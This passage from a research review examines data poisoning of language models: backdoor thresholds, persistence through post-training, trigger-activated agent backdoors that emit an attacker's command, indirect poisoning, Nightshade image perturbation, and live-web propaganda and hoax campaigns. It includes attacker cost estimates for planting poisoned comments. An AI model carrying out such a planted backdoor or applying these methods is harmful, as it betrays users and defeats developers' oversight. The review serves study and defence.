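| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
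| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

The amount of poison predicts the shift much better than the poison rate. At a rate of 0.001%, the shift was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, whose corpus contained 20 times as much poison. The 65-million and 709-million-parameter models shifted by similar amounts when they were trained on similar amounts of poison, although their corpora differed in size by a factor of 11.

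The largest model was trained on nearly as much poisoned text as the 150-million-parameter model at the higher rate, but it shifted by 11.2 points instead of 16.0. Clean text may therefore dilute a planted preference somewhat, though far less than the fixed-share assumption implies. These results all concern rival brands, and ordinary web text doesn't consistently favour one of them. It would contradict a false claim about a vaccine more often.

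### Whether 250 documents can poison any model

Anthropic's finding that 250 documents can poison a model covers only simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, since the model only has to stop making sense. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a harder one, making an AI agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a 100-billion-token corpus, the attack worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Those documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. The comparison is rough, because the 1.4% comes from a single training run and the researchers measured it after post-training.

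The models tested by Souly and colleagues were also small by current standards. Olmo 3's corpus, at 5.9 trillion tokens, was about 23 times larger than their largest. Even the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 would have trained on more than 180 tokens per parameter if it used the whole corpus, whereas their models trained on at most 40. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed fixed from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and may well stay fixed beyond that, but these experiments don't rule out a gradual rise. The experiments from 2026 don't settle the question, since the largest model in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* had 4 billion parameters and the largest that Graf and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion.

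Finally, the team put its poisoned documents directly into the training data. More than half of each document was gibberish, so a quality filter like Dolma 3's would probably have removed many of them. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers was already getting content into a training set, rather than producing enough examples. It points out that someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

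### How many pages an attacker would have to try

If each attempt has a probability p of reaching the corpus, an attacker needs about n/p attempts to place n poisoned documents in it. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the corpus, and about 6,300 of those pages have comments.

This calculation gives an average, so an attacker who makes exactly that many attempts has only about an even chance of reaching 250. For a 99% chance, the expected number of survivors has to be about 289, which takes about 215,000 random pages, or 7,300 with comments. This assumes each page passes or fails independently. If a filter removes whole websites at a time, the attacker needs a larger margin.

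A bigger problem is that the comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents that planted the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens. Each of those documents contained hundreds of tokens of the planted behaviour after the trigger for the model to learn from, while a comment has room for only a few dozen. The table shows how much the size of the attack depends on how much effect each comment has.

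| What the attacker needs | Surviving comments | Random pages to try | Pages with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 comments, if each works as well as a long document | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| As many tokens as 250 long documents | 8,400 | 6.2 million | 210,000 |
| As many tokens as shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference by 11.2 points | 10,400 | 7.7 million | 260,000 |

For a gibberish backdoor, the amount of poisoned data needed may lie between the figures in the first two rows. Short comments provide less text, but they would appear in many more batches, which the Pythia results suggest makes poison more effective. Souly and colleagues didn't systematically vary document length, so these experiments don't establish where in that range the threshold falls.

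The larger attacks would also be easier to notice. Graf and colleagues used 40 different texts for each pair of names, so 10,400 comments would mean posting each text about 260 times. They recommend that websites use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments, which would force an attacker to write more variations or post more slowly.

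## Whether poisoning survives later training

Post-training may remove a behaviour that an attacker planted by poisoning the pretraining corpus, so users may never see it. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor during pretraining, so their results don't show whether it would survive post-training.

### Four attacks on pretraining data

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first experiment to follow poison from pretraining to a finished chatbot. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversation datasets and used the same datasets for preference training. They tried four kinds of attack, each in separate models.

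| Aim | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model write gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Make it repeat its prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Make it comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Make it favour a product or a false claim | No | A consistent bias towards the planted answers |

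Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with a clean model, which is a lenient standard. By that measure, every attack persisted except the one aimed at harmful requests. When they lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack, it still persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, and at 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%.

The failure with harmful requests seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training didn't remove their backdoors. But they had planted those backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, a much more direct method than poisoning a web corpus.

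The models may also have been too weak for the attack to work. When the trigger was present, they often answered harmful requests with nonsense, so the poison had changed their behaviour but not made them useful to an attacker. They had trained on only about 5% of the data that Ai2 used for the full versions, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the full version. A more capable model might have given coherent harmful answers. Another possible reason is that the clean training data contained many harmful requests with safe answers, which differed from the poisoned examples mainly in lacking the trigger.

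### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model makes no mistake on them for training to correct.

Suppose the probability that a model recommends a dangerous brake adjustment is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where

s = a + b × t

and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. A model with a = 4 and b = 0 gives the bad advice 98% of the time, whoever asks. Clean examples about brakes will expose this error, and training will lower a. Once a reaches −6, the bad advice appears only 0.2% of the time.

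A backdoored model with a = −6 and b = 10 gives the bad advice 0.2% of the time without the trigger and 98% of the time with it. Clean examples always have t = 0, so they don't affect b. They barely affect a either, because each one lowers a in proportion to the model's remaining error, which is about 400 times smaller than in the first model. Even if long training lowered a to −8, the trigger would still produce the bad advice 88% of the time.

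A real model doesn't store its backdoor in a separate number. The same parameters take part in many behaviours, so clean training can damage a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe the effect of one small step of clean training as

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

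The backdoor loss measures how improbable the planted response is under the model when the trigger is present, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. η is the learning rate. Each g is a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises its corresponding loss fastest. Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their product positive, and weakens it when they point in opposite directions. In the brake example, the product is so close to zero that the backdoor hardly changes.

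Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents. In their threat model, which differs from web poisoning, an attacker supplies a complete model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor trains the model further. The backdoor initially worked in all 100 test cases. After 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean data, it worked in 8% of cases in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. The product of the gradients was negative at all three sizes, which fits this decline.

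Backdoors that were stronger at the start survived better. Among variants of the 7-billion-parameter model with similar gradient products, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. Two other variants produced the planted response even on clean inputs, 87% and 99% of the time, and both lost it completely during the first pass through the clean data. The brake example predicts this for a behaviour that doesn't depend on a trigger. But their gradient products were also negative, and the experiment didn't separate the two possible causes.

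Reinforcement learning then left the remaining backdoors almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In another test, which placed the trigger near the start of the agent's work, success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but that is only six cases. Zhan and colleagues don't claim to know why backdoors survive this stage. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can penalise only what a model does during that training. If the training tasks never contain the trigger, the model never takes the planted action, so it is never penalised for it.

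More pretraining on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted their switch from English to German in three ways, and each version initially worked almost every time. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. All three versions weakened slowly, but at different speeds. One dropped faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so an early decline is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. The researchers drew no general rule from the three cases.

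This leaves a gap in the evidence about models such as Olmo 3, which go through midtraining before post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists the effect of midtraining on poison as an open question.

### Planted brand preferences fade

Graf and colleagues also took their models with planted brand preferences, fine-tuned them on clean safety and chat data, and measured the preferences again. The table shows the shift towards the planted name, relative to clean models, before and after fine-tuning. The figures are averages over three pairs of rivals at a poison rate of 0.1%.

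| Parameters | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it. The amount of fine-tuning relative to pretraining can't explain this. Every model had the same fine-tuning data, but the largest had 20 times as much pretraining text as the smallest, so fine-tuning made up a smaller share of its training.

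Raising the poison rate didn't help the preference last in the largest model either. At poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, the shifts after fine-tuning were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. With 20 test pairs for each of three rivalries, a shift of 2.6 points corresponds to one or two pairs out of 60. The decline from 19 points is clear, but the test is too small to show whether the remaining shift is real or whether the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept more of the preference than the 709-million one.

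Some of the decline may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but used a chat format after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model might still have the preference but show it less in a chat.

They also repeated the experiment with poison that wasn't labelled as a conversation. After fine-tuning, this version left a shift of 9.0 points in the 65-million-parameter model, slightly more than the labelled version did, and no shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Larger models may be better at distinguishing web text from chats, so that training on one has less effect on the other. The differences are small and this explanation is a guess, but if it is right, realistic comments would also have less effect on a finished assistant than the main results suggest.

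### Agents that write an attacker's command

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on a user's computer. The main experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poisoning could make agents run an attacker's command. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb each, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that write computer commands, through supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

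The attacks used two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger is harmless-looking text that could appear in a user's request, so the attacker wouldn't need contact with the agent after release.

The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and had it answer each one 32 times. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of the 32 answers contained the attacker's command. They argue that this measure suits agents, which may encounter a trigger many times. The table also gives the success rate for a single answer. All figures are averages over three training runs.

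| Parameters | Trigger | 32 tries, after fine-tuning | 32 tries, after all post-training | Range over three runs | One try, after all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 55.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
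| 1.7 billion | Rare | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 13.1% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, the largest agent wrote the attacker's command about half the time on a single try, and individual runs ranged from 37% to 62%. The rare trigger was much weaker, producing the command in 1.8% of answers. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the command, 32 tries would produce it at least once on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on certain prompts, and most prompts didn't set off the backdoor in any of the 32 tries.

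The researchers looked for the command in the agents' answers but didn't run it. They used another language model to check a sample from the poisoned agents, and it judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger would have worked as written.

Preference training and reinforcement learning changed the results little, as in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor here, whereas it weakened the one in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, which already worked in an agent before fine-tuning. The backdoor planted by the poisoned web text seldom worked in the pretrained models because they hadn't yet learned to respond as agents. In the largest model, the rare trigger worked on only 0.4% of prompts just after pretraining, compared with 13.1% after fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily conclude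 that there was no backdoor.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning at any stage. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After all post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right program to run in 67.2% of test tasks, and the clean agent did so in 64.6%. Without the trigger, poisoned agents wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers. Clean agents never wrote it, even when the trigger was present.

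The figures above are for the more effective of two kinds of poison. With the other, the ordinary trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest agent, even with 32 tries. The researchers suggest that the weaker kind teaches a habit of responding in a certain way, which clean conversations can overwrite. The stronger kind seems to teach the model something it treats as a fact. Clean post-training teaches the agent to use its tools but never contradicts that fact, so the agent can act on it later. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

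Lower poison rates weakened the attack sharply. In single runs of the largest model with the rare trigger, the attack's success rate within 32 tries after post-training fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. The researchers attributed the slightly higher 1.4% at 0.0005% to chance. On a single try at that rate, the agent wrote the command about once in 1,400 answers. In further runs with only 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to plant gibberish, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes.

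### Why size might have opposite effects

Larger models kept less of a planted brand preference but were more likely to write an attacker's command. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this.

| | Brand preferences | Agent backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 billion to 4 billion |
| Trigger | None | Ordinary or rare |
| Pretraining text | 2.6 billion to 52 billion tokens, more for larger models | 100 billion tokens for every model |
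| Post-training | Fine-tuning on safety and chat data | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with many computer tasks |
| Measure | Which of two statements the model finds more likely | Whether an answer contains the command |
| Smallest to largest model, after post-training | 7.4 to 2.6 points | 13.1% to 92.7% (ordinary trigger, 32 tries) |

The trigger may explain the difference. Fine-tuning can change how a model answers any question that compares two companies, which can weaken a preference that applies to everyone who asks. It has much less opportunity to change how an agent responds to a trigger that appears in no clean example. However, Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences without a trigger, and these still had an effect after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relation to model size. Large models therefore won't necessarily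 lose a planted preference just because it has no trigger.

The post-training data probably matter as well. Half of the agents' main fine-tuning data consisted of computer tasks, from which the agents learned the skill they needed to carry out the attack. A larger model learns that skill better. Chat data do not similarly strengthen a preference for Citroën over Renault, and may make the model's comparisons more balanced.

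The choice of measure explains less. Allowing 32 tries makes the agent backdoor look stronger, but the single-try rate also rises with size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. The measure does change what the trend means, though. Graf and colleagues could compare the same preference before and after fine-tuning, so their figures show how much of it survived. The agent experiment has no such comparison, because the pretrained models could rarely show the behaviour. Its larger models may have learned the backdoor better, or been better at turning it into a working command, even if they forgot as much of it as the smaller models did.

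The agent trend is also less regular than the main results suggest. In an additional run, the researchers put 50,000 poisoned documents into a 40-billion-token corpus for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the rare trigger worked on 20.8% of prompts after post-training. The rate was only 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which had the same number of poisoned documents in a corpus two and a half times as large. The smaller model's rate was also far above the 4.0% it averaged in the main experiment, which used about ten times as much poison. These are single runs, and they show how much the outcome can vary for reasons nobody has identified. The results for the ordinary trigger are more convincing because the differences between model sizes are larger than most of the variation between runs.

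The most plausible explanation is a combination of the trigger and the post-training data. Planting both behaviours in the same models and giving them the same post-training would test this directly. Until someone does this, it is risky to extend either trend to commercial models, which are far larger than 4 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* predicts that the vulnerability will be at least as severe at that scale, but Zhan and colleagues tested coding agents with up to 30 billion parameters and found that vulnerability did not increase steadily with size.

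### Behaviour that never appears in the training data

In all these attacks, the poisoned text contains or describes the planted behaviour, so someone who knew what to look for could search the corpus for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tested indirect poisoning, in which the planted behaviour appears nowhere in the training data.

One method was designed to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and keeps them out of the dataset. The owner then adds other text that affects a model in nearly the same way as training on the secret would. If the gradient of the added text points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret, each training step on that text also makes the secret response more likely. The same relation between gradients determines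 whether clean training strengthens a backdoor.

The dataset's owner checks a suspect model by entering the secret prompt and seeing whether the response's tokens are among the model's top predictions. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so the chance that a model never trained on the dataset would include a given random token in its top 20 is 20/49,136, or about 0.04%. For a five-token response, the chance that all five would appear is about 1 in 10^17.

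Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 billion or 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poison. In the largest model, they tested four secrets with five-token responses. The probability of matching those responses so well by chance was about 10^−55. Larger models learned the secrets more readily, and scores on ordinary benchmarks didn't change significantly. Poison text created using a model of one size also worked on models of a different size.

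This is strong evidence that a model can learn a response that never appeared in its training data, but the responses in these experiments were harmless strings of at most ten random tokens. No such experiment has shown that indirect poisoning can make an assistant give false medical advice or an agent run a command. The attacker must also know the target model's general design and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

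The added text was mostly incoherent, and a quality classifier rated every piece low quality, so a developer with ordinary filters would probably have removed it. Bouaziz and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining and left the effect of post-training to future work.

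## Poisoning attempts on the live web

Propagandists, hoaxers, artists and site owners have all put false or damaging content online to influence AI systems. A chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have just found it through a web search, which doesn't change the model, but news reports often treat the repetition as a sign that the attempt succeeded. For the main cases, the table therefore lists separately what is publicly known about whether someone published the content, whether it entered training data, and whether it changed a model.

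| Case | Published | Entered training data | Changed a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network of pro-Russian sites | Yes, 3.6 million articles in 2024 | No public confirmation | Not shown; chatbots could have found the claims by searching |
| Chinese state media, written for human readers | Yes | Yes, in an open corpus | Yes, in an experiment; indirect evidence for commercial models |
| Invented hot-dog contest | Yes | Not needed | No, the claim came from live search |
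| Invented eye disease | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| False report of a president's death | Yes | Unknown | Not shown; it appeared in an AI search answer |
| Images altered with Nightshade | Yes | Unknown | Only in researchers' own tests |
| Crawler traps | Yes | One page found in an open corpus | Not shown |
| Poison Fountain's faulty code | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

### The Pravda network

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Researchers now call it the Pravda network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

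Hardly anyone visits the sites, so researchers suspect that the articles are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, which studied the network, called this "LLM grooming", but its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. There is some evidence that propagandists had thought of influencing AI. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", though this doesn't establish that he spoke for the network.

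In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated a Russian network's false claims 33% of the time. According to Tweakers' *Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws*, NewsGuard asked the chatbots about 15 false claims in several ways and collected 450 answers. About 151 repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 gave no information.

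*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions of their own to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support disinformation.

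Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, and five closely matched very specific stories on Pravda sites. These two groups produced 14 and 20 of the links, respectively, so the three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is mostly "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published little, so a chatbot has to use whatever it finds.

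This explanation fits the results, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign. Planted text has the most influence where little else competes with it, so a successful campaign would also show up mainly on obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues therefore seem wrong to argue that successful grooming should produce Pravda links in response to all kinds of question. Their better argument is that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas someone trying to exploit data voids would presumably concentrate on them. The 416 answers also came from just 13 questions, and a different choice of questions could change the 5% a lot. NewsGuard's 33% has the same weakness, as it depends on 15 claims.

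Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots from false stories that end up in search results after many sites have repeated them. A user can't tell from the chatbot's answer which of these happened.

### Live search in the chatbot audits

Neither audit separated what the models had learned from what they had looked up. NewsGuard's own announcement says that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which points to search. So does the behaviour of Microsoft's Copilot, which gave almost all the Pravda links in the test by Alyukov and colleagues. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. A company can make such a change by blocking sites in its search tool, without retraining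 a model. (The block can't have been complete, since Alyukov and colleagues still got links to Pravda sites from Copilot in April.)

NewsGuard reran its general audit of chatbots in August 2025 and found that they repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time. The chatbots could now search the web, so they refused no questions, compared with 31% a year earlier. NewsGuard blamed the increase in false answers on what they found online.

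*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports a more recent and more encouraging test. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. They left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines, which were counted as failing when all the relevant links on the first page gave only false information. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. All 30 narratives had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the chatbots probably relied heavily on live search. One false story concerned a Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled only in June. Google objected that such queries are rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

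Some studies count citations instead. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the US think tank FDD, found that major chatbots usually cited propaganda favourable to US adversaries when answering questions about international conflicts. But NPR found that, for the most part, AI answers cite state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results do. A chatbot can also cite a site to warn against it. When NPR asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate NewsGuard audit, Copilot answered a similar question by citing a fake news site and repeating its false figure.

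Crawler bans may worsen the data voids, but probably more in training than in search. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets barred OpenAI's training crawler, while fewer barred the crawler that fetches pages to answer a user's request.

It isn't publicly known how many Pravda articles have entered the training data of commercial models. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's domains from their data, and they believe nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda in this way before. If they are right, other developers had only their general filters to keep the articles out. If all 3.6 million articles from 2024 had reached a pool the size of Dolma 3's web pages, they would have made up about 0.04% of it. The real share of an English corpus would be much lower, because the network publishes in dozens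 of languages and copies much of what it publishes. The number of articles could still be far higher than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in laboratory tests, but false claims about a war also compete with accurate reports about it.

### State media in training data

The evidence for the influence of ordinary state media is much better. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for text that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

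To test whether such text changes a model, they further pretrained Llama 2, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, on it. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, against about 50% if the documents had made no difference.

The evidence about commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, and completed phrases from general web text no more often. A model that can finish such a phrase was very likely trained on it, though the phrase may have been quoted on another site. In a separate test, nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer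 more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. State media may cause some of this difference, but so may other Chinese text, such as posts by people who avoid criticising the government.

Messing, a member of the team, repeated the tests on newer models and found that they complete state media phrases much more often than the older ones did. Every model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89.

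The Chinese government publishes these articles for human readers, so none of this is data poisoning as defined here. But it makes a deliberate attempt seem more likely to work, especially in languages where one government controls most of the news. State media are a small part of the English-language web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that they supplied 0.2% to 0.5% of the English FineWeb pages in crawls from 2013 to 2020. Those figures include independent public broadcasters, and by early 2020 government-controlled outlets accounted for about two thirds of the state media pages.

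### Invented facts

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. No developer trains and releases a new model that fast, so they must have found the article through live search. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* compares the hoax to a trick for raising a page's search ranking. Discussions of the case often miss the distinction between live search and training data. For example, the security expert Bruce Schneier covered it under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

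The case of bixonimania is harder to interpret. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up this skin condition, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, which has since taken them down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT might then have mentioned bixonimania to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

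The fake studies were public long enough for a crawler to collect them, so a model could have learned about the disease in training. A chatbot could also have found them by searching for the symptoms.

Some people now work together to plant false claims online. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI has attracted 46,000 followers since January 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One of its favourite stories was that US Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies. In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI-generated answer stating that Vance had died and had fatally infected President Trump. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the answer partly to the group's campaign and partly to the AI making false connections between sources. DuckDuckGo relies on models from other companies, including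 Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. If one of those models had learned the story in training, the story should also have appeared in other products that use that model. The answer is therefore evidence that the group affected a search tool's answers, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a model.

### Altered images

Artists can use Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, to alter their pictures before they post them. Nightshade targets the link between a word and what an image generator draws. Suppose an artist has a picture of a dog, x, and the tool has chosen a picture of a cat, y. The tool looks for a change δ that minimises

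distance between F(x + δ) and F(y)

while keeping δ too small for people to notice. F is the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. A person still sees a dog with the caption "dog", but the numbers describe something close to a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

*Nightshade* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. So few can be enough because even a huge dataset may contain relatively few pictures of any one subject. Glaze applies the same principle to style. It might alter a charcoal portrait so that a model's numerical representation of it resembles that of an abstract painting. A model trained on such images to imitate the artist then learns the wrong style.

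For Nightshade to work, the image feature extractor it uses must resemble the one in the developer's model, and its changes must survive whatever the developer does to images before training. In 2025, other researchers presented LightShed, a program that learned to recognise Nightshade's changes and remove most of their effect. If a tool stops working, artists can alter new pictures in a different way, but they can't update copies that other people have already downloaded.

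No public evidence shows that either tool has changed a commercial image generator. If a generator draws a dog badly, an outsider cannot tell whether altered pictures or ordinary mistakes caused it.

### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

Site owners can also use tools against crawlers, such as Nepenthes, which creates mazes of nonsense, and AI Labyrinth, a maze of AI-generated pages that the internet company Cloudflare offers its customers. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* reports that large publishers such as the Associated Press and Condé Nast have begun to use AI Labyrinth. It is mainly meant to waste crawlers' computing power, so it is only incidentally a form of poisoning.

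Crawlers do enter such mazes. IETF's *Feeding the Crawlers*, a set of slides from a 2026 talk, describes a website built to attract crawlers by posing as the site of a fictitious company. In five months, the site answered a billion requests and served 969 million different addresses. The five busiest crawlers made more than three quarters of the requests.

Developers may still filter out a page after downloading it. Suppose one developer fetched a fifth of those 969 million pages, each page had 500 tokens, and filters kept 3%, the rate at which Nepenthes pages passed FineWeb's filters. That would leave about 2.9 billion tokens, or 0.02% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. This is far less than the 5% of random text that barely affected Ru and colleagues' models, so traps of this size are unlikely to make a model noticeably worse overall. The only trap page publicly traced to a released corpus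 is the one Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb.

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, offers site owners faulty code to serve to crawlers. Futurism reports that the project aims to sabotage AI models, and cites a source who told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. Nobody has publicly confirmed who they are. Faulty code can pass filters more easily than nonsense, but the web already contained plenty of it. Nobody has published a test of how much more faulty code training data would need to contain before a model wrote worse programs.

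### What it would take to detect an effect

To show that a commercial model learned a planted claim, outsiders would need to ask it about the claim with search turned off. They would also need to ask an older model whose training ended before anyone published the claim, because the newer model may have made it up. The claim should appear nowhere else. This last condition makes the Pravda network very difficult to study, because a model that could complete sentences from a Pravda article might have learned them from the Russian outlet that published them first.

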